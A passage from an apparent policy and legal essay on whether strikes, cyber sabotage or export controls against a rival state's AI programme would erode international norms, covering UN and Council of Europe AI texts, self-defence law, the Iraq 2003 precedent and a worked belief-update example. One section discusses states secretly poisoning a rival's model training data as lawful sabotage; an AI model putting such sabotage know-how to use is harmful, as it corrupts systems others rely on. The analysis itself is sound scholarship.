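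The written submissions before the meeting also support this. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments therefore come to the UN hoping for more AI, and a state that attacked an AI programme in the name of safety would be addressing governments with other priorities.

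### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a record in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union has ratified the treaty.

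The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The European Union's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state, so four more are needed, including at least three from members. Until the treaty enters into force, signatories only have to avoid defeating its object and purpose. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls this "expressive hard law", in which governments get credit for supporting a binding treaty before the mechanisms to implement it exist.

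Even once in force, the convention would barely apply to the programmes that worry MAIM's supporters. The text adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An intelligence recursion would take place inside a laboratory, before any release, so the research exclusion would probably cover most of it.

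Parties would have to consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, which is more than the General Assembly has asked, but each party would still make its own decision. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, observed that the draft often contained "very general and abstract provisions" because it had to suit countries with different legal and political traditions.

### Summits and military AI

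Governments have described the danger of advanced AI most plainly in the declarations from a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories, including the United States and China, promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies in response, cooperating where appropriate.

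At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen AI companies, one of them Chinese, went further and voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. These promises are the nearest thing to a rule about what anyone may build.

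The later summits moved away from catastrophic risk. China signed the Paris declaration of February 2025, which put more weight on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to. A year later, both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was also voluntary and general.

The Assembly limited its 2024 resolutions, the Panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI, so military AI is covered by separate declarations. In December 2024 the Assembly also affirmed that international law applies to military AI. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration under which states should, among other things, be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. The separate REAIM series of international summits produced a call to action in The Hague in 2023,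 which about 60 countries endorsed, including the United States and China. China did not endorse the follow-up document in Seoul in 2024. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the resulting document, and the United States and China did not.

### What governments have not agreed

None of these texts bans building superintelligence. Governments have not defined a dangerous AI programme or agreed on any means of enforcement against a state that runs one.

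The programme a rival would fear most also falls largely outside both the civilian and the military texts. Suppose a government is using a closed laboratory to automate AI research, partly for strategic advantage. The UN's civilian bodies have no mandate to discuss the programme's military side, the Council of Europe convention exempts most of the research, and the military declarations concern how armed forces use AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, acknowledged the difficulty at the first Dialogue, saying that AI does not stay within civilian use, since the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

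An attacker therefore could not present a strike as enforcement of an existing AI rule. The targeted state would have a stronger case under the existing texts, because it could cite the General Assembly's statement that all states should have equal opportunities to develop AI. Existing shared norms protect AI development more than they restrain it, so supporters of preventive action have to hope for new ones.

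### How far the norms have spread

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe how norms take hold. First, a norm's promoters persuade some governments to adopt it. Many norms never reach a tipping point, but if enough governments adopt one, it spreads quickly because the rest want to be seen as respectable members of the group. Eventually, officials follow it without much thought.

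Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Some of these must be critical states, without which the norm could not achieve its purpose. Their example is the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which had about 60 supporters in May 1997 and roughly twice as many by December. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, yet it protected people in most of the world. But a limit on superintelligence would fail at its main task if either of the two leading AI powers stayed out, so both are critical.

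The norm that governments should discuss AI at the UN and draw on shared evidence has advanced furthest. Well over a third of UN members, 117 in all, voted for the Panel, so judging by numbers alone, the norm is spreading. But one of the critical states rejects it, and voting for a panel of experts commits a government to very little, so it is safer to say that the norm is only starting to spread.

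Human rights limits on the use of AI are still emerging. The Assembly adopted them without a vote in 2024, but the silence of so many governments at the Dialogue suggests that agreement on the wording was stronger than commitment to the limits. Twenty states and the European Union have signed the Council of Europe convention, though signing is a weaker step than adopting it. Counting the Union's 27 members separately gives 47 states, fewer than the roughly 65 that would make up a third of the world's states.

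Responsible use of military AI is also an emerging norm, but support for it seems to have fallen recently. The number of states endorsing the REAIM summit texts dropped from about 60 to 35, though the texts differed, so the drop may partly reflect what states were asked to sign. A norm against building dangerously capable AI has hardly emerged. It has promoters such as MIRI, which has drafted a treaty, and some support from company promises and the acknowledgement of danger at Bletchley. No AI norm is as settled as the general ban on the use of force.

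### Whether there is anything to erode

A sceptic can say that premise 1 is false in any sense that matters. Norm erosion is the loss of a norm's influence, and a norm has no influence if governments would behave the same way without it. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have stopped a training run because of a UN resolution. On this view, a strike might be illegal or reckless, but there is too little multilateral AI governance for it to undermine.

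The sceptic is largely right about substantive norms. No ban on superintelligence exists, so unilateral action cannot weaken one, and a strike on a training site would do little damage to the rule against AI uses that violate human rights.

The procedural norms are a harder case. They have some authority, because nearly 170 states sent representatives to Geneva and governments across most rivalries voted for a common source of evidence, but they are still easy to damage. States can treat a violation of a settled norm as an exception and keep following the norm, whereas an emerging norm still depends on persuading governments one at a time, and any that have not yet committed themselves can decline. If a state attacked a rival's AI programme in early 2027, the second Dialogue would meet soon afterwards to seek its first common understandings, and the Assembly would then have to decide whether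 to keep the Dialogue and the Panel.

Fear of attack could also reduce the evidence available to the Panel, which relies on research that others publish and has no right to demand more. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Panel members have already warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late. A government that expected others to use information about its data centres to target them would have a reason to publish less.

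Losing the prospect of a later agreement that restrained dangerous programmes would matter more than losing two days of discussion a year. The present texts leave room for such an agreement. The Council of Europe convention's drafters expected further instruments to supplement it, and Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair of the first Dialogue, hoped the Dialogue would become AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter.

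The size of this loss depends on how likely the agreement was before the attack. Suppose the chance was 10% and a strike halved it. The expected loss would be 5% of the agreement's value, which could be a great deal if the agreement would have prevented a catastrophe. Someone who puts the original chance near zero should think the loss is near zero too. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, called agreement among all 193 members "almost impossible", which gives some support to the pessimists.

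But an agreement to restrain the most advanced AI would, at least at first, need only the few states that can build it, above all the United States and China, rather than all 193 UN members. These states are also the most likely to attack each other's programmes. A strike might therefore drive away one of the two governments whose consent matters most, even if most of the Dialogue's participants were willing to keep talking. It could do more harm to the channel for AI talks that American and Chinese leaders ordered in May than to any talks in Geneva.

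Multilateral AI governance is already declining for other reasons, and a strike would add to any damage. The United States rejected the Panel, and both it and China stayed out of the declaration at A Coruña, though no strike had taken place. Governments are also dividing their efforts, as China promotes a World AI Cooperation Organization and the United States promotes its own partnership. If the Dialogue collapsed a year after a strike, it would be hard to tell how much the strike had contributed.

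## Whether preventive action against an AI programme is lawful

No AI treaty forbids or permits an attack on a rival's data centre, so its legality depends on rules that states made for other purposes, above all the UN Charter's rules on when a state may use force. The separate law of armed conflict governs what armies may attack once a war has begun, and a state could obey it fully in a war it had no right to start.

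### What the Charter allows

Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, members must refrain from "the threat or use of force" against the territory or political independence of any state. A peacetime missile strike on a data centre falls under this ban unless an exception applies, even if a company owns the building and nobody dies.

The ban on threats is a problem for MAIM. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes MAIM as extending to strikes on the energy infrastructure that powers AI training. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that openly threatened an illegal strike would therefore break the UN Charter before it launched anything. In practice, the ban on threats restrains states very little. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, a 2025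 article on how the law treats preparations for war, finds the doctrine on threats underdeveloped, and states have tolerated nuclear deterrence for decades.

A state may use force without the target's consent in two situations. One is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and its right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

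The other exception to the UN Charter's ban on force is authorisation by the Security Council. Under *Chapter VII* of the Charter, the Council can act against any "threat to the peace", even if no attack has happened or is imminent. It can impose economic sanctions and, if those would be inadequate, authorise force. The Charter therefore allows preventive force, but only if nine of the Council's 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes it. The United States and China are both permanent members, so each can block action against its own AI programme.

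### Imminence and the attempts to loosen it

Article 51 of the UN Charter, read strictly, permits self-defence only after an attack has occurred. Britain, the United States and Australia hold that the older customary right of self-defence survived the Charter and covers an imminent attack.

The classic test of imminence comes from a raid in 1837. American sympathisers were using a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. A British force crossed the border and burned the boat. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told Britain that it would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation", and that its actions had stayed within the limits of that necessity. Lawyers have since turned this into two requirements. Force must be necessary, meaning that nothing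 else would avert the attack, and proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than averting the attack requires.

In its National Security Strategy of 2002, the year before it invaded Iraq, the US government argued that the imminence test had become too narrow, because terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction might strike without visibly mobilising first. It argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting early, even if nobody knew when or where the attack would come. The government called this pre-emption, but much of it was preventive, since it covered attacks that nobody had yet planned.

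In 2004, a UN panel on security threats gave the main objection to unilateral preventive action. It argued that a state with good evidence of a distant danger has time to take it to the Security Council and, if the Council refuses to act, to try persuasion, deterrence or containment. The panel also thought that allowing one state to act alone against distant dangers would mean allowing every state to do so.

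Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more modest change in 2012. His principles concern attacks by non-state groups such as terrorists, and list timing as only one of several factors for judging whether an attack is imminent. The American government endorsed the approach in 2016. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed it too in January 2017, in *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*. Three months later his Australian counterpart, George Brandis (2017), argued in *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law* that a state may act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", when an attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim will otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively.

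The campaign group Rights Watch (UK), in *Most significant shift in a generation*, replied that a threat must be immediate, specific and identifiable, and that Wright's position was dangerously eroding the legal limits on force. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”—Part I* criticises the speech for conflating two very different interpretations of imminence. Almost no AI programme will qualify as an imminent threat if governments take imminence to mean that the attack is close, but many might if they take it to mean that the chance to prevent the attack is about to pass.

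Critics also object that Bethlehem drew on discussions among officials from a few militarily active states, whose opinions don't amount to the practice of all states. Wright conceded that some governments had legitimate concerns about aggressive neighbours abusing such a doctrine. He also said that Britain does not accept the use of force "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place". Most proposed strikes on AI programmes would have that purpose, so even Britain, one of the more permissive governments, appears to rule them out.

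### A training run six months from completion

Suppose State A believes that State B will finish a training run in six months and that the resulting AI will be dangerous. B denies it. No inspector has access to the site, and A is considering an air strike.

State A must first identify the armed attack it is defending itself against. Finishing an AI model is not an armed attack, and state B breaks no general rule of international law by training one. Lubin finds that the UN Charter barely restrains even the development of weapons in peacetime. If A fears that B will use the AI against it, A needs evidence that B has decided to do so, not just that B will soon be able to.

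If A instead fears that B will lose control of the AI, A's legal case is harder to make because nobody in B is planning an attack, although the danger may be greater. Some governments accept self-defence on another state's territory when that state cannot or will not stop an armed group, and A could argue that the future AI is a non-state attacker that B is unable to restrain. But those governments had in mind existing groups with members and plans, whereas A would be attacking a site because an attacker might later emerge there.

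Suppose A gets past this difficulty. Webster's test then rules out the strike, because six months leaves plenty of time to deliberate. Bethlehem's factors are more generous, though they were not written for a dispute between two states:

- **The nature and immediacy of the threat.** The completion date is fairly close, but A doesn't know when harm would follow, or whether it would.
- **The probability of an attack.** Experts disagree widely about the danger of advanced AI in general, and A knows less about this model than its builders do.
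- **Any pattern of continuing armed activity.** A terrorist group may have a record of bombings. B has none, unless it has already used AI to attack A.
- **The likely scale of the harm.** This is A's best point, since the harm could be enormous.
- **Other opportunities to act with less damage.** A may argue that once the run ends, B can copy the model to hidden sites, after which no strike would work. That could well be true.

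A can also argue under Brandis's test that it will lose its last chance to defend itself unless it acts. But if that chance lasts until the training run ends, A still has almost six months, and the argument supports a strike near the end of that time more than one today. B could also copy a partly trained model earlier, so A can't be sure when its last chance will come. In any case, the test requires an attacker already committed to an armed attack, and the fact that A is running out of time to respond doesn't show that B is.

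A must also show that its action is necessary, meaning that it has no other reasonable option, but six months is long enough for direct talks, an offer of mutual inspections or a complaint to the Security Council. The Council may investigate a dispute under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with peaceful settlement, and parties to the dispute must abstain when it votes on such decisions. In principle, B therefore could not veto an inquiry into its own programme, though permanent members have seldom observed this rule in recent decades and B's allies might use their own vetoes. Even so, A will struggle to argue that going to the Council would have been useless if it never tried.

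A also has to show that bombing would avert the attack. A single strike would probably only delay B, and a longer campaign is harder to defend as proportionate. A strike is also harder to defend if the building runs hospital records or payment systems for people unconnected to the training run.

Brandis and Wright both require a state to have a reasonable and objective basis for thinking an attack is imminent, and to make that judgement in good faith and on sound evidence. Satellite images might show A how many chips B has and how much power the site draws, but they cannot show what the model will be able to do or what B's leaders intend. B's refusal to admit inspectors adds little evidence of an imminent attack, because no treaty obliges B to admit them.

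The claim could succeed on different facts. Suppose A intercepts orders for B's armed forces to disable A's air defences with the model on the day it is ready, ahead of an invasion. B rejects a final demand to stop, and the model will be beyond A's reach once finished. A government that accepts the last-window test might then find A's strike lawful. Attacks on nuclear programmes, including Iran's, have raised similar questions about weapons not yet built. The decisive evidence in A's case concerns B's war plans, and it would count in much the same way if the new weapon were a missile.

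If A strikes without such evidence, it has probably committed an armed attack itself. B may then claim a right to use force in self-defence, provided that force is necessary and proportionate.

### When waiting for imminence means waiting too long

The usual rule requires a threatened state to wait, on the assumption that it will still be able to defend itself later. A can reasonably reply that superintelligence might make that assumption false. If B gains an advantage that nobody can reverse, or loses control of an AI that nobody can stop, the first unmistakable evidence of danger may arrive when defence is no longer possible. A right to self-defence that begins only then would be useless to A. *Article XII*, from the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty against superintelligence, appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter on similar grounds.

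Some existing legal arguments support a similar conclusion. Brandis discusses a logic bomb, malicious code that lies dormant until certain conditions activate it. If activation is likely and would certainly cause grave harm, he doubts that the victim must know the exact moment of activation before it may act. The international lawyers Grimal and Pollard (2022) go much further in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*. They would let AI systems with physical bodies authorise pre-emptive force against grave threats that are not yet imminent, a position they call highly provocative.

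The logic bomb is a useful comparison, but it is already in the victim's systems and is meant to do harm. A training run takes place on State B's own territory, and its product could be valuable, dangerous or disappointing. State A would have to show that the run resembles the bomb, which State B denies.

The argument also has no obvious limit. If the scale of a possible harm can make up for its low probability, a 1% chance of a billion deaths counts as much as ten million certain deaths. Most governments would consider preventing ten million deaths enough reason to bomb a building. Many states could produce a 1% estimate that no court could easily refute. B could make the same argument about A's AI programme, and would have more reason to fear a first strike once A had claimed the right to launch one.

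A is therefore right that the law of self-defence handles this danger badly, but that doesn't entitle A to judge the danger alone. Chapter VII already allows the Security Council to act against a threat before it is imminent, though B or a friendly state could block action if either has a veto. Someone convinced that B's programme would kill everyone might reasonably decide to break the law, but it would be more candid to defend the strike as a justified breach than to call it self-defence.

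### Sabotage below the level of force

Most of MAIM's milder measures are cyber operations, and lawyers disagree more about these. To decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force, many governments compare its effects with those of a physical attack. Code that burns out thousands of processors by making a cooling system fail is a strong candidate, while code that only corrupts a file probably doesn't qualify.

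The lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen have applied the law to sabotage of China's AI development, and the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* summarises their argument. They focus on data poisoning, in which an attacker secretly alters a model's training data so that the model works badly. They reject self-defence as a justification because China's AI research is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. But they think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force, in which case the United States would not need to claim self-defence.

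They also consider the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another over matters that each state may decide for itself. They argue that whether an operation breaks this rule depends on the outcome the attacker intends. If the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected prerogative, the operation may be unlawful. They conclude that some carefully designed sabotage would be lawful, since no rule bans cyber sabotage as such, just as none bans espionage as such, though they say they are not advocating it.

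Their conclusion about force is plausible for a narrow operation that makes a model less accurate. It is weaker if someone later installs the model in a hospital or a weapon and the hidden fault kills people, especially if the attacker could have foreseen this. Data poisoning is an odd tool for a state that fears losing control of AI, because it makes a powerful model's behaviour harder to predict.

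The rule of non-intervention poses a bigger problem for the strategy that MAIM's supporters want. A state can decide for itself whether to develop AI, at least while no treaty limits its choice. If state A secretly slows state B's project and demands nothing, A may be able to argue that it has not coerced B. Under the bargaining version of MAIM, A tells B to stop a training run or admit inspectors and threatens sabotage if B refuses, which looks much more like coercion. The open demand could lead to an agreement, but it also makes the sabotage harder to defend in law.

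Corn and Jensen's summary also leaves out sovereignty as a separate rule. France, Germany and the Netherlands hold that a cyber operation can be unlawful because it violates another state's sovereignty, even without force or coercion. The African Union adopted a similar position in 2024. Britain disagrees, and Lubin quotes the Pentagon's top lawyer, who doubted in 2020 that every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace breaks international law. If the French view is right, much of the sabotage that Corn and Jensen consider lawful may be unlawful. A government planning sabotage has an interest in the British view, but may reject it if its own data centres are targeted.

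Under a voluntary norm that the General Assembly endorsed in 2015, states also should not use cyber operations, contrary to their legal obligations, to intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. Because the norm covers only operations that already break the law, it does not resolve the disagreements about sovereignty or coercion. Each state also decides which of its infrastructure is critical. A cloud data centre that serves banks would easily fit the description, but a closed site used only for training fits it less well because it doesn't serve the public.

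If the sabotage does break a rule, A might still claim that it was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. This justification fails in the six-month case because B's training run is not unlawful. Corn and Jensen reach a similar conclusion about most Chinese AI research. An AI treaty could change this, because a state that secretly broke the treaty's limits would be acting unlawfully and others could respond.

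A state may plead necessity to excuse an unlawful act if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. The plea does not require B to have done anything wrong. It cannot excuse aggression, so it would not excuse an air strike, but it may be A's best defence for sabotage. When Hungary used the plea to justify abandoning its part of a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held in 1997 that even a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

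Hungary lost because the dangers it feared were uncertain and it had other ways of dealing with them. A would probably lose for the same reasons. B could also argue that AI development is one of its own essential interests. A state also cannot rely on necessity if it helped to cause the situation, which could be a problem for any government that has spent years racing the rival it now wants to stop.

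### Export controls

A state that refuses to sell chips to a rival uses no force and hacks no computers. Its refusal is generally unfriendly but lawful unless it has promised to trade. The International Court of Justice took a similar view of the American trade embargo in its Nicaragua judgment of 1986. Most large economies, however, have made trade commitments as members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, prohibits most bans and quotas on exports.

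The agreement's security exception lets a member take action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, including trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment and an "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government may judge for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected this view in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine. It held that panels can decide whether an emergency exists and whether a government is invoking security in good faith, though it left governments wide discretion over how they respond.

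The legal case for chip controls is strongest where the chips would go to an army or its suppliers. It is weaker where they would go to a company training a commercial model and the government mainly fears that the AI itself will be dangerous. That fear may well concern an essential security interest, but the government would still have to show that one of the listed circumstances applies. Years of poor relations might not amount to an emergency, and the possibility that an AI may one day escape control does not fit easily within the phrase "emergency in international relations".

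China began a WTO dispute over American chip controls in December 2022. Even a clear ruling might have little effect, because the losing government could block it by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has lacked enough members to hear cases since 2019. The controls also cover some chips made abroad with American technology, which raises the separate question of whether one country may regulate sales between companies in two others. The legality of chip controls is therefore arguable, but the legal case for them is much stronger than the case for a strike.

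### Lawful and legitimate

Premise 2 holds that preventive action breaches shared norms or openly disputes them. This is easy to show for a peacetime strike, at least with respect to the ban on force, but much harder to show for export controls or careful sabotage. However, whether an act is lawful does not determine how it affects cooperation. An illegal act can still win approval, as when an independent commission called NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo illegal but legitimate.

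Lawful acts can also damage norms, such as a norm of sharing information about AI. Suppose A poisons B's training data by a method that Corn and Jensen would accept, and B finds out while the two are negotiating inspections. B may have no legal complaint, but it would have a strong reason to keep A's inspectors away from its computers.

An unlawful strike might leave the ban on force largely intact if most governments condemned it and refused to treat it as a precedent. The ban could be weakened more if governments accepted the attacking state's claim that an untested model six months from completion counts as an imminent armed attack. The strike would then be lawful, and every other state would have the same right to strike based on its own estimate of a rival's AI.

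## Pretext and disbelieved threat claims

A government that bombs a rival's data centre will probably say that the AI inside was dangerous. Premise 3 is that other states will doubt this claim. They may think the attacker is mistaken about the danger, or that it attacked for some other reason.

### Pretext, error and mixed motives

A pretext is a reason a state gives for acting that is not its real reason. In 1938 Hitler justified his demands on Czechoslovakia by citing the plight of its German minority, but he wanted the territory.

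A pretext can also be true. An assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo in 1914, and Austria-Hungary used the murder to start a war with Serbia that some Austro-Hungarian leaders already wanted. The legal scholar Nafziger, who treats Sarajevo as one of three historical pretexts for force, argues that the law is badly equipped to evaluate such justifications. An accuser could be right about how dangerous an AI programme is and still use that danger as a pretext for crippling a competitor.

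By one test, a state's stated reason for an attack is a pretext if the state would have attacked even if it had thought the reason false. If it would have held back in that case, but was wrong about the danger, it made an honest error. A state exaggerates when it believes in some danger but claims more certainty, or a larger threat, than its evidence supports.

Governments usually have several motives at once. *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* (2007) discusses a "hierarchy of motives" test for wars fought to rescue another country's people, under which selfish motives are acceptable as long as the humanitarian one comes first. Applied to AI, the test would allow a state to want the commercial benefits of a strike if fear of the AI was its main reason. But outsiders can't see how a government ranks its reasons, and its own officials may disagree on the ranking.

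Observers can judge from an attacking state's behaviour whether it believed its own threat claim. In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state's failure to report its use of force to the Security Council may indicate whether it believed it was acting in self-defence. Similarly, if a state feared that a rival would lose control of an AI, it would have reason to warn the rival's engineers and show them its evidence. If it never tried to do so, its claim is harder to believe.

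### Iraq in 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 mainly on the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In February Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, had presented satellite photographs and intercepted conversations to the Security Council and said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials also said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

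UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections. They found no stockpiles, but did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, reported that Iraq had not accounted for some of its old stocks, and said he needed months more. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He thought the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges, and said that documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

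The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country. Its 2004 report concluded that in 1991 Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme. It also judged that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. That was a much more distant danger than the invading governments had described, though a defender of preventive war could still call it real.

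Whether the claim about Iraq's weapons was a pretext is still disputed. Official inquiries mostly blamed bad intelligence and overconfidence. An American presidential commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about the weapons, and Britain's Chilcot inquiry found in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. But the motives were mixed. Paul Wolfowitz, then the deputy defense secretary, said in May 2003 that officials had settled on the weapons as the reason for war because everyone could agree on it. It was also the reason that persuaded people. *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (Goodman 2006) cites an analysis of polls by the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann, who found that only small minorities of Americans favoured invading to save Iraqis from Saddam, promote democracy or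 safeguard oil.

The American and British governments, which had other reasons for war, probably made an honest error about whether Iraq had the weapons and made it worse by exaggerating. When the Pew Research Center polled nine countries a year after the invasion, majorities in France and Germany said that American and British leaders had lied about the weapons, while Americans and Britons were more likely to think the leaders had been misinformed. A government that was mostly mistaken about a threat can therefore still be disbelieved as a liar.

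The damage spread to other justifications for force. When the weapons were not found, some supporters defended the war as a way to rescue Iraqis from a tyrant. The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón did so in a debate, published as the Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005). His opponent, Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch, replied that defending the invasion in humanitarian terms had given humanitarian intervention a bad name.

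It is harder to measure how long the distrust lasted. In August 2013 the British government accused Syria's government of a chemical attack near Damascus. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and MPs narrowly refused to support military action. UN inspectors soon confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin, though they had no mandate to say who used it. Many MPs had other objections, such as the risk of being drawn into a civil war, so Iraq explains only part of the vote.

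French and German officials also doubted American warnings in early 2022 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and commentators often cited Iraq as one cause. Russia invaded within weeks, confirming the warnings. Lost credibility can evidently recover, at least when later events show whether a new claim was true. But if a state successfully prevents a danger, the event that would have confirmed its warning never happens.

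### Why claims about AI are harder to check

The dispute over the aluminium tubes is the part of the Iraq case most like AI, because analysts looked at the same objects and disagreed about their purpose. A chip cluster's purpose is even less fixed, since its owner can serve customers with it in the morning and train a new model on it in the afternoon. Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but a rival would worry most about unreleased models.

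The threat claim would also be harder to check afterwards. The occupation of Iraq allowed the Iraq Survey Group to establish that the weapons claim was false. After a strike on an unfinished training run, nobody could establish what the finished model would have done. The attacker could never prove its claim, even if nobody refuted it, so each government could go on believing what it had before.

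The accuser also has a commercial interest. Chinese AI models are often cheaper to use than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*. Slowing Chinese developers therefore helps American companies, whether or not it improves safety. The claims about Iraq's weapons gave the accusers no such commercial benefit, though many people suspected that they wanted Iraq's oil.

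Suspicion of this kind is common in the United States too. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed some accounts of AI's future as "science fiction" and said that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". Huang is not a neutral judge, because a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea of a race with China benefits the companies that promote it. Its main example is Alexandr Wang, who took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Donald Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Within weeks Wang had co-written the paper proposing MAIM. He may well believe both messages, but a reader in Beijing could reasonably think that the MAIM proposal was meant to help America win.

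A threat claim is also harder to believe when the accuser is building the same technology. If the technology itself is dangerous, the accuser's own programme is dangerous too, and it ought to slow down. If the danger depends on who controls the technology, the rival can make the same complaint about the accuser. A government can sincerely hold the second view, since it may trust its own institutions and have good reasons to distrust its rival's, but other governments have no particular reason to share that trust. The claim would be easier to believe from a state that had already restricted its own programme, because a state that merely wanted to beat its rival would be unlikely to do that.

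### How much an attack should change an observer's mind

An attack on an AI programme may be only weak evidence that the programme was dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observing government thinks there is a 30% chance that State B's programme is dangerous. It expects State A to attack the programme 90% of the time if it is dangerous, and 50% of the time if it is not, because A might be mistaken or might want to hold back a competitor. Seeing A attack should then raise the observer's estimate from 30% to about 44%.

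Suppose there are 1,000 such cases. In 300 the programme is dangerous, and A acts in 270 of them. In the other 700 it is harmless, and A acts in 350. The programme is therefore dangerous in 270 of the 620 cases where A acts, or about 44%. Seeing A launch an air strike, despite all the risks, raises the observer's belief that the programme is dangerous from 30% to 44%, so the observer still thinks it is probably harmless.

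Suppose instead that an independent body must review A's evidence before A acts, and that this cuts the share of harmless programmes A acts against to 10%. A now acts against 70 of the 700 harmless programmes and still acts against 270 dangerous ones. It is right in 270 of 340 cases, so belief in its threat claims rises to about 79%. The increase comes entirely from A acting against fewer harmless programmes. The example doesn't show whether states would accept such a review.

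The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as a few more invented cases show.

| Case | Belief before | A acts if dangerous | A acts if harmless | Belief after A acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 30% | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| With independent review | 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Review also blocks some justified action | 30% | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Observer thinks A would attack regardless | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
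| Observer starts out sceptical | 10% | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| Sceptical observer, with review | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

An observer who thinks A would attack regardless learns nothing from the attack. One who starts out sceptical about AI may remain undecided even if it trusts the review completely.

The calculation treats honest errors and pretexts alike, because either leads A to act against a harmless programme. This is right for an observer who only wants to know whether B was dangerous, but the two problems need different remedies. Better intelligence would reduce A's errors but would not stop a government that was looking for an excuse.

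The model also leaves out any evidence that A publishes, which could matter more than the attack itself, and what A stands to lose by acting. Helping one's own companies is a weak reason to risk war with a nuclear power, so observers might reasonably put the chance of an unfounded strike well below 50%, and the chance of unfounded export controls higher. An observer may also profess disbelief because it trades with B or fears A. Finally, danger is a matter of degree, and an observer could accept that a programme carried some risk but think the risk far too small to justify bombing it.

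### Chinese reactions in 2026

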